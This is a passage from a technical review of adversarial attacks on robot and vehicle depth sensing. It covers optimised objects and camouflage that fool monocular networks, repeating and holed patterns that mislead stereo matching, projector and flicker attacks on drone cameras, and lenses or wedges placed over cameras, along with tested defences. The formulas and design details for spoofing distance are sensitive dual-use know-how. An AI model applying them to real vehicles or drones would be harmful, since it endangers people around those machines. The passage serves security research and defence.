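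In *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated inconspicuous objects optimised to increase errors in depth estimation. Their program first found the parts of a scene that most affected a target's estimated depth. An image generator then added a plausible object there, such as a manhole cover or a pile of leaves, while the program adjusted its shape and texture to increase the depth error.

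In 459 KITTI scenes, four such objects increased the target's estimated depth by an average of 46% across five networks, so an estimate of 20 m would become 29.2 m. One object increased it by about 14%. When the generator added objects without steering, Monodepth2's estimate fell by 0–4% on average.

That result seems to contradict π-Jack, in which ordinary objects had large effects. Differences in how the studies measured change may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues' measure lets increases and decreases cancel out, while Zheng, Hu and colleagues averaged the size of the change regardless of direction. The π-Jack program also searched for the most effective object and position, whereas an unsteered generator isn't optimized to cause errors.

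### Tests with real cameras

All five of these studies also tested their attacks outside the computer, with very different equipment.

| Study | Physical test | Effect on estimated depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Patch on a real car, three driving routes | Mean error 7.77 m, against 0.64 m without the patch |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Printed road and model car at 1:50 scale | 109% increase |
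| Zheng, Lin and colleagues | Textured model car at 1:24 scale, 300 photographs | Mean error 10.2–10.7 m, against 1.1–1.2 m |
| Zheng, Hu and colleagues | Ordinary objects in 200 scenes at test sites and closed roads | Mean change 10.14 m |
| Chen and colleagues | One printed object at a test site | Increase of 11% for a vehicle, 18% for a cyclist and 42% for a pedestrian |

Cheng and colleagues' test is the most convincing for a moving vehicle because it used a full-size car in changing light and from changing positions. They also converted the depth maps into 3D points and ran a vehicle detector on them. The detector found the car in 90.70% of 1,291 frames without the patch and in 5.16% of 1,278 frames with it.

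The error of about 10 m in the 3D²Fool test needs careful interpretation because the car was only about 20 cm long. A 1:24 model at 40 cm makes an image as large as a real car at 9.6 m, and the network had learned from real roads. The test shows that the printed texture still worked when photographed, but not that it would work on a full-size car outdoors. The test also removed a difference in blur that could distinguish the two distances. With the 5 mm example lens focused at infinity, the blur kernel is 33 pixels wide for an object at 40 cm but only 1.4 pixels wide for one at 9.6 m.

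An average in metres may also not show how much an error matters. Many π-Jack targets were trees and buildings, and 10 m may be a small fraction of the distance to a distant building. Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier tests and chose vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians instead. Vehicles were among the harder targets for π-Jack in simulation, but the median change was still 11.18 m.

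Chen and colleagues took their pictures with a RealSense D435i stereo camera but reported only Monodepth2's estimates. If they had also published the camera's stereo depth for the same scenes, readers could have directly compared the network's estimates with depth measured from disparity. A printed manhole cover should have had little effect on the stereo distance of a pedestrian standing behind it, unless the print disrupted the stereo matching.

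### Larger models and unfamiliar ones

Larger models seem harder to fool, but the evidence is limited. Of the five networks in Chen and colleagues' tests, the original Depth Anything, a large model released in 2024, had the smallest shift in its depth estimates, at 29% with four generated objects. But Liu, Wu and colleagues' road patch shifted its estimates by about 50%.

However, when Chen and colleagues tested that road attack, it shifted Depth Anything's depth estimates by only 4%, and Monodepth2's by 31% instead of the 249% in the original study. They used vehicles and people already in the scenes, some of them beside the road, while Liu, Wu and colleagues pasted obstacles directly behind the patch. This difference probably explains much of the gap, and it suggests that a road marking works best on an obstacle directly behind it.

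Both studies tested Depth Anything only with digitally edited pictures. Their physical tests, like those of Zheng, Lin and colleagues, used Monodepth2, which dates from 2019. Those tests are therefore weak evidence of how a print would affect a model a company might install today.

Recent attacks on models built from DINOv2 have mostly changed pixels directly. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents an attack on attention, the mechanism by which these models combine information from different parts of a picture. The attack worsened depth estimates even though it wasn't designed to, but it did not outperform an attack designed for depth. Keeping depth software secret could therefore give less protection when the software is built on a public model, because an attacker can study that model without seeing the company's additions.

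An attack developed on one network doesn't always work on another. When Liu, Wu and colleagues optimised a road patch on one network and tried it on a different one, it had almost no effect. The π-Jack scenes transferred much better, losing only 2 to 3 m of their average effect on two other networks. Those three networks were closely related, but the difference also fits how the attacks work. A misleading perspective depends on cues that many networks learn, rather than on one network's parameters as an optimised texture does.

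### Training against attacks and filtering the picture

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers add attacks to the training pictures and train the network to give correct distances anyway. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the traditional version needs measured distances, which self-supervised training doesn't have.

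According to Zheng, Hu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues' solution is to put the attack in only the later of two video frames. The clean frame then shows that the estimated depth is wrong, whereas if the attack appeared in both frames, the network could learn a false depth that was consistent between them.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues tried both kinds of training against π-Jack, using 100 examples of the attack. The standard version reduced the mean error by 0.88 to 1.89 m, depending on the network. Cheng and colleagues' version reduced it by 2.42 to 2.91 m but left errors of 8.7 to 12.3 m. The comparison covers only attacked scenes, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced accuracy on scenes without an attack. Zheng, Hu and colleagues think the defence works better against printed patches than against ordinary objects, and that 100 examples were too few to cover the possible arrangements.

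More varied training may make a network harder to fool, even when it isn't designed to counter attacks. In the 3D²Fool simulations, a network called Robustdepth had a mean error of 2.24 m under attack, compared with 12.75 m for Monodepth2. Its error on a normal car was also lower, at 0.13 m against 1.25 m. Zheng, Lin and colleagues credit training on simulated bad weather, although other differences between the networks may have contributed.

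Filtering the picture takes less work because it requires no retraining. Cheng and colleagues tested their patch against image compression, fewer brightness levels, added noise, a network that reconstructs the picture, and median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours. Errors stayed above 5 m with every filter except median blur, which weakened the patch but also made estimates for the normal car much worse. These filters would probably not stop π-Jack, because a ladder is still recognisable in a compressed picture.

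*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a newer defence that combines several sets of DINOv2's internal features before estimating depth. The depth test used 648 indoor pictures with small digital changes to their pixels, so the test doesn't cover printed patterns or misplaced objects.

### Whether these networks use blur

An ordinary picture contains some defocus blur, so a network could in principle learn depth from it. Van Dijk and de Croon list blur among the cues that people use, but they did not test for it because they expected KITTI's low resolution to hide it. *DepthCues* does not include blur in its six tasks. Neither study rules out that networks use blur, but neither gives a reason to rely on it as protection against spoofing.

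Converting blur into metres requires the aperture width and focus distance, and an ordinary network usually receives neither. A network trained with one fixed camera could learn them indirectly. A large model trained on pictures from many cameras could learn at most a looser rule, such as that a blurred background behind a sharp face is farther away. A printed photo with a blurred background would also satisfy that rule.

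Shrinking the picture before analysis also reduces the already small blur from a small robot lens. Reducing a picture from 1,920 pixels across to 640 cuts the example lens's blur from 6.7 pixels to 2.2 at 2 m, and from 1.3 to 0.4 at 10 m. A fisheye lens with a focal length of 2 mm and a 1 mm aperture would produce only about 0.3 pixels of blur at 2 m, even at full resolution. Blur is more useful to a robot arm looking at an object half a metre away, where the example lens produces 27 pixels of blur at full resolution and 9 after shrinking. But a network will benefit only if using blur improved its results during training, and familiar shapes and perspective are often easier cues to use.

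## Two-camera stereo and patterns that mislead matching

A stereo camera measures the ladders and road markings that mislead a monocular network as it would any other object, because it doesn't rely on the usual size of a car or the appearance of a road. To fool stereo, an attacker has to make the software match the wrong points between the two images. Researchers have done this by placing printed patterns in front of real cameras, and repeating patterns have worked most reliably.

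### From two pictures to a depth map

Stereo starts with calibration. An engineer photographs a known target, such as a chessboard, with both cameras, and software works out each lens's distortion and the cameras' relative position. The software then warps each new pair of pictures so that any point in the scene appears on the same row in both, a step called rectification. To match a point between the two pictures, it then only has to search along one row.

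For a pixel in column x of the left picture, the software computes a matching cost for column x − d in the right picture, for every disparity d up to some maximum. The cost is low when the two spots look alike. A simple version adds up the differences in brightness over a small window. The software picks the disparity with the lowest cost and converts it to depth using Z = Bf/d, where B is the baseline.

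The costs for one pixel are often ambiguous, so most software also performs cost aggregation. It favours disparities that neighbouring pixels share, because most surfaces are smooth.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) explains that learned stereo networks keep this sequence but replace its steps. One part of the network turns each picture into features, sets of numbers that describe each pixel's surroundings. The network compares the features at every candidate disparity and stores the results in a large array called a cost volume, which another part smooths. The final step turns the costs into probabilities and uses them as weights to average the candidate disparities.

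That average can be wrong when two matches look equally good. For the slatted fence described earlier, equally probable disparities of 11 and 64 pixels would average 37.5 pixels, or 8.5 m, although the fence is at 5 m and the false match is at 30 m.

### What a flat picture leaves open

Two cameras measure a printed picture of a corridor as being at the distance of the paper, and the print helps them by adding detail to a wall that might otherwise be blank. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, point out that two images are enough to determine the distance of a point if both cameras can see it, the surface looks the same from both positions and the detail around it is distinctive. Learning is useful where these conditions fail, but attacks can also work there.

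A repeating pattern lacks distinctive detail. Suppose that a pattern with spacing s faces the cameras at distance Z, and the software pairs each stripe with one that is n repeats away. The estimated distance is then

Z·B/(B − n·s)

With a 120 mm baseline and a pattern that repeats every 60 mm, a matching error of one repeat puts the surface at either twice or two-thirds of its true distance. These ratios stay the same as the robot approaches.

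Stereograms use this effect deliberately. In a single-image stereogram, small changes in the spacing of a repeating pattern create the impression of a three-dimensional shape. A Japanese team reported in 2018 that a stereo camera measured a flat display as hollow when it showed a stereogram. Ordinary floors can cause similar errors. In the support thread *Wrong depth value D410*, Lars described a RealSense camera facing a floor with a repeating pattern. Such floors normally left gaps in the depth map, but this one produced a wrong distance.

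Blank areas are ambiguous because every shift matches equally well. The learned parts of a network can also respond to a pattern in ways that a direct comparison of brightness would not.

Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori (2024), in *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance*, tested whether trick art is a fourth way to mislead stereo matching. They covered a simulated cube with one of two illusion pictures or an ordinary picture of a wall, then measured its distance with semi-global block matching, a common method that doesn't use machine learning. For each distance, they reported the farthest point on the cube after discarding the most distant 0.1% of points.

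| Cube size | True distance | Illusion 1 | Illusion 2 | Wall picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3 m | 14.8 m | 13.3 m | 2.9 m |
| 2 m | 5 m | 16.7 m | 12.7 m | 17.8 m |
| 20 m | 4 m | 5.1 m | 5.0 m | 4.2 m |
| 20 m | 6 m | 8.6 m | 15.7 m | 6.2 m |
| 20 m | 10 m | 16.7 m | 17.8 m | 12.7 m |

The illusions did worse than the wall picture in most of these tests, but the farthest point shows only the worst part of the depth map. The simulated camera also had very little disparity to measure. The reported distances all fit a camera in which one pixel of disparity corresponds to 16.7 m, so the true disparity at 10 m was only 1.7 pixels. A reading of 16.7 m at that distance is an error of two-thirds of a pixel. Block matching doesn't use perspective, so the errors probably came from blank or repeating areas in the pictures, not from the illusion that a person sees.

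Kawaoka and colleagues also taped 50 cm prints to a real wall and viewed them with a commercial ZED stereo camera. The camera placed some points behind the wall for both illusions but none for the wall picture. In a flight simulator, a drone using stereo crashed into the 20 m cube with the first illusion, but only at the lowest of 18 settings for how strongly it avoids obstacles (1.0, compared with a default of 5.0). The drone never hit the 2 m cube.

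### Attacks on the pixels

In the first attacks on stereo networks, Wong and colleagues altered the left and right digital pictures separately, changing each pixel by at most 2% of the brightness range. They counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. With the example stereo pair, a surface at 5 m would have to appear about 26 cm too far away to count as wrong. That error and a complete disappearance count equally in this measure.

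An attack calculated in a single step raised the share of wrong pixels in the network PSMNet from 3.3% to 97.3%, and a longer calculation raised it to 100%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The weakest attacks mainly damaged areas with little detail, such as the sky. Stronger ones also changed the depth of detailed surfaces, where simple matching should work. Two networks that explicitly compare features were more robust than PSMNet, which leaves the comparison to learned filters, but the better of the two still got about 87% of pixels wrong.

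Each of those attacks was calculated for one pair of pictures. *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets* (Berger, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) instead used a pair of faint square tiles, one for each camera, each 64 pixels wide and repeated across the whole picture. The same pair worked on many scenes and caused errors of 48% to 88% in the networks it was designed for. Tiles designed for one network, AANet, caused errors of 53% and 62% in two others. The sky was again among the most vulnerable areas, with 73% of its pixels wrong, compared with 17% for cars.

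A poster can't reproduce either attack, because it looks nearly the same to both cameras. The attacker would need access to the image data or the optics, for example to place a filter over the lens, as Berger and colleagues suggest. He and colleagues later showed that contaminating just one of a commercial stereo camera's two views can corrupt its depth.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, Cheng, Healey and Wu (2021) designed an attack that a print could imitate more closely. They made the same change to each physical point in both pictures. The difference in brightness between the two views of a point stays the same, so the attack should do little harm to software that compares brightness directly. But changes of up to 6% of the brightness range raised errors in three networks from under 0.5% to between 64% and 84%. The researchers took this as a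 sign that the networks had not really learned to match.

In *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, a later version of the work, Cheng, Wu and Healey digitally added 40-by-40-pixel patches. Each covered less than 2% of the picture, but 4.5% to 9.1% of all pixels were then wrong, so the errors spread well beyond the patch.

### Repetition with gaps

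Repetition alone may not mislead stereo matching when it covers only a small area. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) digitally placed repeating patches in KITTI driving scenes and estimated their distance with RAFT-Stereo, a widely used network. The network estimated that a plain repeating patch at 7 m was 7.1 m away, perhaps because the patch's edges and surroundings were enough for it to find the correct match.

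Adding regular gaps between the repeats changed the estimate to 7.2 m with horizontal gaps, 12.7 m with vertical gaps, and 14.1 m with a grid of both. Vertical gaps repeat along the rows the software searches, which would explain their larger effect. Xing and colleagues say they have not worked out the underlying theory.

They then had a program optimise the texture and gaps together so that the patch would seem infinitely far away. The patch measured 0.89 by 1.26 m and stood at 5 m. They counted only pixels that the network placed much too far away. These made up 97% of the patch in one network, 92% in another and 55% in PSMNet. The patterns from the two full-image attacks, reused as patches, reached at most 8%.

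Xing and colleagues also tested a printed patch, taking the left and right pictures one after the other with a single iPhone that they moved 30 cm in between. The networks still placed the patch too far away, but by less than in the digital tests. The researchers attribute the smaller error to changes in lighting and the imprecise way they took the pictures. The patch also disrupted the depth map from an Intel RealSense D435i, whose two cameras are fixed in place, at several angles and distances, but they show this only in pictures, without error figures.

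Liu, Kuang and colleagues tested a wider range of designs on nine networks. Patches optimised pixel by pixel usually worked on the network they were designed for but rarely on others. When patches designed for one network were tested on another, the estimated depth was wrong over less than a tenth of the patch in at least 85% of the 72 pairings.

The researchers then tried a search program that chose from about 44,000 combinations of simple features, such as shape, colour, repetition, sharpness and cut-out holes, instead of adjusting individual pixels. The program used only the networks' outputs. The best patterns made those outputs wrong over 62% to 90% of the patch. They also transferred much better between networks. In 60% of the pairings, the output was wrong over more than half of the patch on a network the search had not used.

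Of the nine best patterns, eight repeated, eight had no blur and seven had dense holes. Liu, Kuang and colleagues think these features disrupt different stages of stereo. Repetition gives the early matching stage several equally good candidates, and sharp edges make the similarity stronger. Holes then undermine the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar disparities, because the cameras see the more distant background through them, right next to the patch.

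The attack can also work against stereo methods that do not use machine learning. One of the patterns badly distorted the depth maps from three traditional methods, including the block matching that Kawaoka and colleagues used.

For a field test, the team mounted two industrial cameras 30 cm apart on an unmanned vehicle and drove it towards two patches, stopping 2 m away. One patch used repetition and holes, and the other was a pixel-optimised design that the team had strengthened by repeating it.

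| Distance | Patch with repetition and holes | Pixel-optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 91% wrong | 44% wrong |
| 4–6 m | 67% wrong | 7% wrong |
| 6–8 m | 37% wrong | 4% wrong |
| 8–10 m | 22% wrong | 8% wrong |

The patch with holes still caused wrong depth estimates over more than 40% of its area in shade and in direct noon sun, and over more than half when turned by 45 degrees. However, the vehicle had no lidar to measure true distances, so the researchers coloured in the patches on the recorded images and used the same network's estimates for the coloured areas as the reference. The percentages also don't show whether the patch seemed too near or too far, or by how many metres.

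### A vehicle in camouflage

In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) covered a whole vehicle with an optimised texture, as 3D²Fool did against monocular networks. They tried to give each part of the vehicle the same estimated depth as the background beside it, because a vehicle that appears infinitely far away still leaves an outline in the depth map.

They report three measures:

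- **Hiding error** is the share of the vehicle's pixels whose estimated depth still differs from the nearby background by more than a set threshold. A low value means that the vehicle is well hidden.
- **Coverage** is the share of the vehicle's pixels whose estimated depth the texture changed.
- **Collision rate** is the share of simulated runs in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, hit the vehicle.

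The table gives the range across five stereo networks in the CARLA driving simulator. It includes two earlier patch attacks, PASM and one by Cheng, Healey and Wu.

| Texture | Hiding error | Coverage | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 57–79% | 1–9% | 0% |
| PASM patch | 41–50% | 9–15% | 7–15% |
| Cheng, Healey and Wu's patch | 44–61% | 8–18% | 4–17% |
| Zhao and colleagues' camouflage | 6–8% | 55–60% | 62–76% |

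The earlier patches were weak partly because their designers treated the right picture as a sideways-shifted copy of the left, which is accurate for a flat surface facing the cameras but not for the curved body of a car. Zhao and colleagues rendered the car separately from each camera's position. When they designed their texture using the left camera's viewpoint for both pictures, coverage fell from 57% to 2%. An attacker therefore needs to get the stereo geometry right, even with a texture that covers the whole car. The comparison with the patches is still uneven, because the camouflage covered a much larger area.

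The hiding error is also flawed because a vehicle can count as hidden when the estimated depth of the background shifts, even if the vehicle's own estimated depth doesn't change. The background estimate probably shifted too in RAFT-Stereo, where the hiding error fell by 70 percentage points although the texture changed the estimated depth of only 57% of the vehicle's pixels.

For a physical test, the team 3D-printed a car at 1:30 scale and took 300 pairs of pictures with two iPhones. Hiding error was 7% to 10% with the camouflage and 40% to 56% without it. A car at this scale is about 15 cm long, so the reported distances of 12 and 24 m are presumably scaled up. Like the 3D²Fool model, the printed car does not show whether the texture would work on a full-size car outdoors.

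### Making false matches harder

One defence, used by Cheng, Wu and Healey, replaces the learned comparison with a hand-designed one based on the census transform. The transform compares each pixel with its neighbours and writes 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. The method then scores a possible match by counting the digits that differ between the two pictures. A small change in brightness affects a digit only if it reverses which pixel is brighter, and a change that is the same in both pictures usually alters both sets of digits in the same way. A network still smooths the scores and fills in difficult areas.

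The full-image attack made 64% to 84% of pixels wrong in three ordinary networks and 6.2% in the census network. The small patches made 4.5% to 9.1% wrong in the ordinary networks and 0.85% in the census network. The researchers ensured that the attack program could calculate through the census step, which would otherwise have blocked it and made the defence look stronger than it was. On the KITTI leaderboard, the census network's error on ordinary pictures was 2.39%, compared with 1.65% for the best network the researchers considered.

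The census transform can't distinguish identical repeats of a pattern, because they produce the same digits. RealSense cameras use census comparisons, and the DepthVanish patch still disrupted one of these cameras.

Rejecting ambiguous matches is a better response to repetition. A tuning guide from Intel RealSense describes a second-peak threshold, which controls how much better the best match must be than the second-best. In one example, doubling the threshold replaced an area of false depth with pixels marked as having no depth. Comparing a wider area around each pixel removed the error altogether. Rejecting matches turns a spoofed distance into a gap in the depth map, which the robot must not treat as free space.

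The infrared projectors that help some stereo cameras with blank walls may also help with repeating patterns. According to Intel RealSense's *WhitePaper on Projectors for RealSense D4xx 1.0* (2019), the D435 projects about 5,000 spots in a partly random pattern, and irregular spots should make it easier to tell printed repeats apart. But sunlight can drown out the spots, and they get fainter with distance. Xing and colleagues do not compare results with the D435i's projector on and off, so their test doesn't show how much it helps.

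A left-right consistency check matches the left image to the right, then the right to the left, and removes pixels where the two results disagree. It helps with partly hidden surfaces and random errors. It should help much less with repeating patterns, because a match that is off by one whole repeat can look equally good in both directions. On a pattern with 12 repeats, only the repeat at the end would have no match. None of the attack studies reports a test of this check.

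A third camera can rule out false matches if it is well placed. With two cameras 12 cm apart, the slatted fence at 5 m could also appear to be at 2.7 or 30 m. With a pair 17 cm apart, the false distances are 3.1 and 12.1 m, so only the true distance fits both pairs. But if the third camera is 24 cm from the first, twice the original baseline, 2.7 and 30 m remain possible. Three equally spaced cameras therefore give no protection against this kind of error. An attacker who knew the spacings could look for a finer pattern that gives both pairs the same false distance, although the cameras would resolve it only at closer range. These results follow from the geometry, and the printed-pattern studies did not test three cameras.

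Newer networks also use more context to choose between matches. *Global Regulation and Excitation via Attention Tuning for Stereo Matching* (2025) reports better accuracy in ambiguous areas when the network collects information along the whole search line. This result applies to ordinary scenes, not to patterns chosen to defeat the network.

Retraining helps mainly against known attacks. Wong and colleagues reduced PSMNet's error from 97.3% to 2.7% by training it on their altered pictures, but a new attack designed against the retrained network raised the error to 13.8%. Liu, Kuang and colleagues trained three networks on sharp, repeating patterns with dense holes. The original patches then caused errors in no more than about 5% of their area. When the researchers repeated the search on the retrained networks, they found new patterns that caused errors in 29% to 34% of the area.

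### The same patterns through one lens

Most of these patterns should not mislead depth from focus, because repetition doesn't create a second sharpness peak of equal height. They should not mislead depth from defocus either. The blocks in Liu, Kuang and colleagues' field test, for example, were 10 cm wide, far above the spacing of about 3 mm at which patterns begin to cause errors with the 5 mm example lens.

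The lens's small size limits how well it could correct the stereo result. RAFT-Stereo placed the gridded patch at 14.1 m when it was 7 m away. With the example lens focused at infinity, the blur would be 1.9 pixels at 7 m and 0.9 pixels at 14.1 m, a difference that software could perhaps detect in good light. At 3 m, where the field-test patch was most effective, the blur would be 4.4 pixels, which is much easier to distinguish from a distant background.

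Holes and blank areas are more likely to disrupt a focus sweep. Three of the nine best patterns in the search were a single plain colour with holes cut in it. A focus sweep would find little detail on the coloured parts and might return gaps there. At the edges of the holes, it could mix the patch's distance with the background's.

Camouflage is harder to assess. A fixed sharpness score has no learned response that the texture could trigger, so it should measure the vehicle's distance correctly within its short range. But a network that estimates depth from a focal stack could have its own weaknesses.

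None of these studies tested its patterns on a focus or defocus camera, so the comparison relies only on reasoning from optics. A simple first test would be to photograph the same printed patches with a stereo camera and a focus-sweeping camera. This would favour the focus-sweeping camera because the attackers designed all these patterns to defeat stereo, so a fair comparison would also need patterns designed to defeat focus.

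## Attacks with light and on the lens

An attacker who shines a lamp into the camera or alters the glass in front of it changes the light on its way to the sensor, unlike one who puts up a printed pattern, so the blur and disparity in the picture may not match any real surface. Researchers have misled stereo cameras and monocular networks this way. For depth from defocus, the best measured case involves a jumping spider rather than a robot, so the effects on focus-based sensors described below are mostly deduced from optics.

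### False obstacles from two lamps

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, placed two projectors side by side and aimed each at a different camera of a stereo pair. Each camera recorded the lamp aimed at it as the more prominent one, and the matching software paired these two bright spots although they came from different lamps. Suppose that the lamps are a distance d apart, at distance Z from cameras with baseline B. If the beams cross, so that the right-hand lamp shines into the left camera, the software calculates a distance of

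Z·B/(B + d)

This is the formula for a mismatched repeating pattern, with the two lamps as neighbouring repeats. For lamps 1 m apart and a baseline of 12 cm, a stereo camera 4 m away would report an obstacle at 0.43 m. If the beams don't cross, the plus sign becomes a minus, and lamps farther apart than the cameras give a negative depth, which no point in front of the cameras can have. But glare covers many pixels, and software can still find a match within it that puts the obstacle far away.

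Bright lamps also cause lens flare. Some of the light bounces between the glass surfaces inside the lens and forms a faint green spot, or ghost, on the opposite side of the picture. Anti-reflection coatings weaken these ghosts but don't remove them. Stereo software can pair the ghosts in the two pictures just as it pairs the lamps. A lamp can cause flare even from outside the camera's view. At night, the attack worked on a drone from about 45 degrees to the side, although the drone's cameras covered only 30 degrees to each side.

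Zhou and colleagues tested two commercial stereo cameras, a ZED and an Intel RealSense D415, and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone. The drone reported false distances from 0.5 to 16 m. Its avoidance system reacts to obstacles nearer than 6 m, and projectors at the standard setting produced false readings within that range from up to 13 m away at night and 7 m in daylight. In flight, the drone stopped while the pilot was pushing the throttle forward. In a mode that steers around obstacles, it drifted off course.

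At night, crossed beams gave readings within about half a metre of the predicted distance. Uncrossed beams were harder to control. From 4 to 8 m away, they made the drone report an obstacle at 10.5 to 16 m, although the calculation for the ghosts predicted one no more than about 1 m away. An attacker can therefore choose between a near and a far obstacle more reliably than they can set an exact distance.

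Strong daylight weakens the attack. It could fail above 4,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day, because the camera's automatic exposure makes the background clearer and the lamps less prominent. A fast drone is also hard to keep in the beams.

The defences that Zhou and colleagues tried did not stop the attack. The false obstacle remained when they switched on the RealSense's infrared system, probably because the lamps washed out its projected pattern. Polarising filters reduced glare from sunlight but not the direct beams or the ghosts. A lens hood would block flare only from lamps outside the view. The researchers also suggest looking for saturated pixels or adding lidar, but tested neither. A left-right consistency check would probably not help, because the two bright spots match each other in both directions.

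### Stripes from a flickering light

An attacker can also use flickering light without aiming it at the cameras. Many image sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes the picture one row after another. A light that flickers too fast for people to notice can expose some rows more than others, which leaves horizontal stripes in the picture.

Guo and Tan (2025), in *Rolling in the Deep*, simulated a surface that reflects or emits such light in front of a drone's stereo cameras. They added the stripes to KITTI driving images and estimated depth with PSMNet, one of the stereo networks used in the earlier pixel attacks. The effect depended on how well the two cameras were matched.

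If the cameras are perfectly aligned and synchronised, both record the same stripes on the same rows. Horizontal stripes provide no disparity, so they should not affect a simple comparison of the two images. But PSMNet overestimated the distance to parts of the surface, sometimes by tens of metres. Guo and Tan suggest that such stripes were missing from its training data.

Real stereo cameras are usually slightly misaligned. Rectification corrects this only after the sensors have recorded the images, so it lines up the objects but leaves the stripes at different heights on the surface. A small timing difference between the cameras has a similar effect. In both cases, PSMNet could estimate that parts of a surface 7 m away were only about 2 m away, the shortest distance it could report.

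These results came from random flicker. Guo and Tan also used knowledge of the network and cameras to design flicker that made false obstacles appear nearby even when the cameras were perfectly matched. They have not tested the attack on a physical stereo camera. PSMNet's learned comparison had also already proved more fragile than explicit matching in other attacks. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, should prevent the stripes, though the whole picture's brightness could still vary between exposures.

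### An extra lens

An attacker can target a monocular network by changing how large an object looks. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* by placing a small lens in front of the camera. A concave lens shrinks the picture and should make a car seem farther away, while a convex lens enlarges it and should make the car seem nearer. If the network judged distance by size alone, shrinking a car to 80% of its normal size would multiply its estimated distance by 1.25.

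The researchers photographed cars 6, 9 and 12 m away with a phone and with a camera on a research vehicle, then estimated their distances with Monodepth2. For the car at 12 m, the phone pictures gave an estimate of 12.7 m without an added lens and 10.6 to 16.7 m with various concave lenses. The vehicle's camera gave 11.7 m without an added lens and 10.6 to 13.1 m with one. The attack could change the estimated distance by several metres, but not always in the intended direction.

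The paper reports average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These rates measure the gap between the network's estimate and the depth the attacker predicted, not how far the car seemed to move, so a lower rate means the attacker had better control. Even without an added lens, the network's error was between 3% and 15%.

Part of the gap between predicted and estimated depth for convex lenses seems to come from a sign error in the published formula. A convex lens forms its image behind the camera lens, but the formula treats that image as if it were in front. In one test with a car at 9 m, the formula predicts 7.2 m. Correcting the sign gives 8.0 m, which is closer to both cameras' estimates of about 8.2 m.

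Digital tests also suggest that size was not the only cue. Enlarging the area around a car threefold reduced its estimated distance from 24.7 to 11.4 m, but shrinking the area around another car to 60% increased the estimate only from 14.0 to 14.8 m. Estimates based on size alone would have been 8.2 and 23.3 m. This is consistent with van Dijk and de Croon's finding that a related network relied more on where a car met the ground than on its size.

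An added lens often blurs the part of the picture behind it, and strong blur sometimes prevented the software from detecting the car. An extended version of the study, *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), took blur into account when choosing the lens, which brought the estimates closer to the attacker's target. Blur could also reveal the attack. Zhou and colleagues propose a blur detector that would warn the driver, but the first study did not test one against the attack.

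The same lens should affect depth from focus much more strongly, although neither study tested this. Let P be the power of the added lens in dioptres, positive for a convex lens and negative for a concave one. Ignoring the small gap between the lenses, a surface at distance u comes into focus as if it were at distance u′, where

1/u′ = 1/u − P

A concave lens of −2 dioptres would make a car 12 m away focus as if it were 0.48 m away. The focus measurement would therefore underestimate the car's distance, while a monocular network would tend to overestimate it. A convex lens of the same strength would leave the car blurred at every normal focus setting, because the camera would have to focus beyond infinity.

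Much weaker lenses could be more deceptive. A convex lens of 0.4 dioptres, placed 5 cm from the camera's lens, would make a wall at 2 m focus like one at 10 m while changing the wall's apparent size by only about 2%. A focus sweep would find a clear peak at the wrong distance. A defocus pair or a coded aperture would give the same error, and taking more pictures through the added lens would not correct it, because the lens changes the light before it reaches the camera.

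Weak lenses centred over each camera would affect stereo less than depth from blur, because they mainly change the size of both images. One large lens covering both cameras would shift the stereo distance by the same formula as for blur, since blur and disparity share the same geometry, but it would have to be wider than the baseline.

Stereo is more vulnerable to a thin glass wedge over one camera. A wedge that bends light by half a degree would shift the example camera's disparity by 23 pixels. A surface at 10 m could then appear at 5.8 or 37 m, depending on the direction of the shift. Neither lens study tested a wedge. A stereo camera that recalibrates itself might also correct the shift as ordinary misalignment.

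### Why a spider jumps short in red light

Coloured light can shift focus as an added lens does. Simple lenses bend green light more strongly than red, so the two colours focus at different distances behind the lens. *Depth Perception from Image Defocus in a Jumping Spider* (Nagata, 2012) used this effect to test how *Hasarius adansoni* judges the distance to its prey.

Each of the spider's two main eyes has a retina with four layers. The two deepest layers respond to green light, but green light comes into focus only on the deepest one. The layer above it always receives a blurred image, and the amount of blur depends on the distance to the prey. Spiders with only one main eye uncovered still jumped accurately, which ruled out stereo. They also did not make the head movements that some insects use to judge depth, and their main eyes cannot adjust focus.

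Nagata's team then compared four spiders' jumps in green and red light, matched to stimulate the spiders' visual pigment equally. Jumps averaged about 1.0 times the actual distance in green light and 0.90 times in red. Making the red light six times brighter barely changed the average, to 0.89, so dimness did not explain the short jumps.

Red light blurs the picture on the upper layer as much as a nearer object would in green light. If d is the true distance, the model predicts that the spider will jump a distance d′, where

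1/d′ = 1/d + (1/F_green − 1/F_red)

F_green and F_red are the focal lengths of the eye in green and red light. The term in brackets acts like the power of an added concave lens, and the percentage error grows with distance. The predictions matched the jumps well. The sample was small and the distances were only a few centimetres, but the jumps are direct behavioural evidence that altered light can cause errors in depth from defocus.

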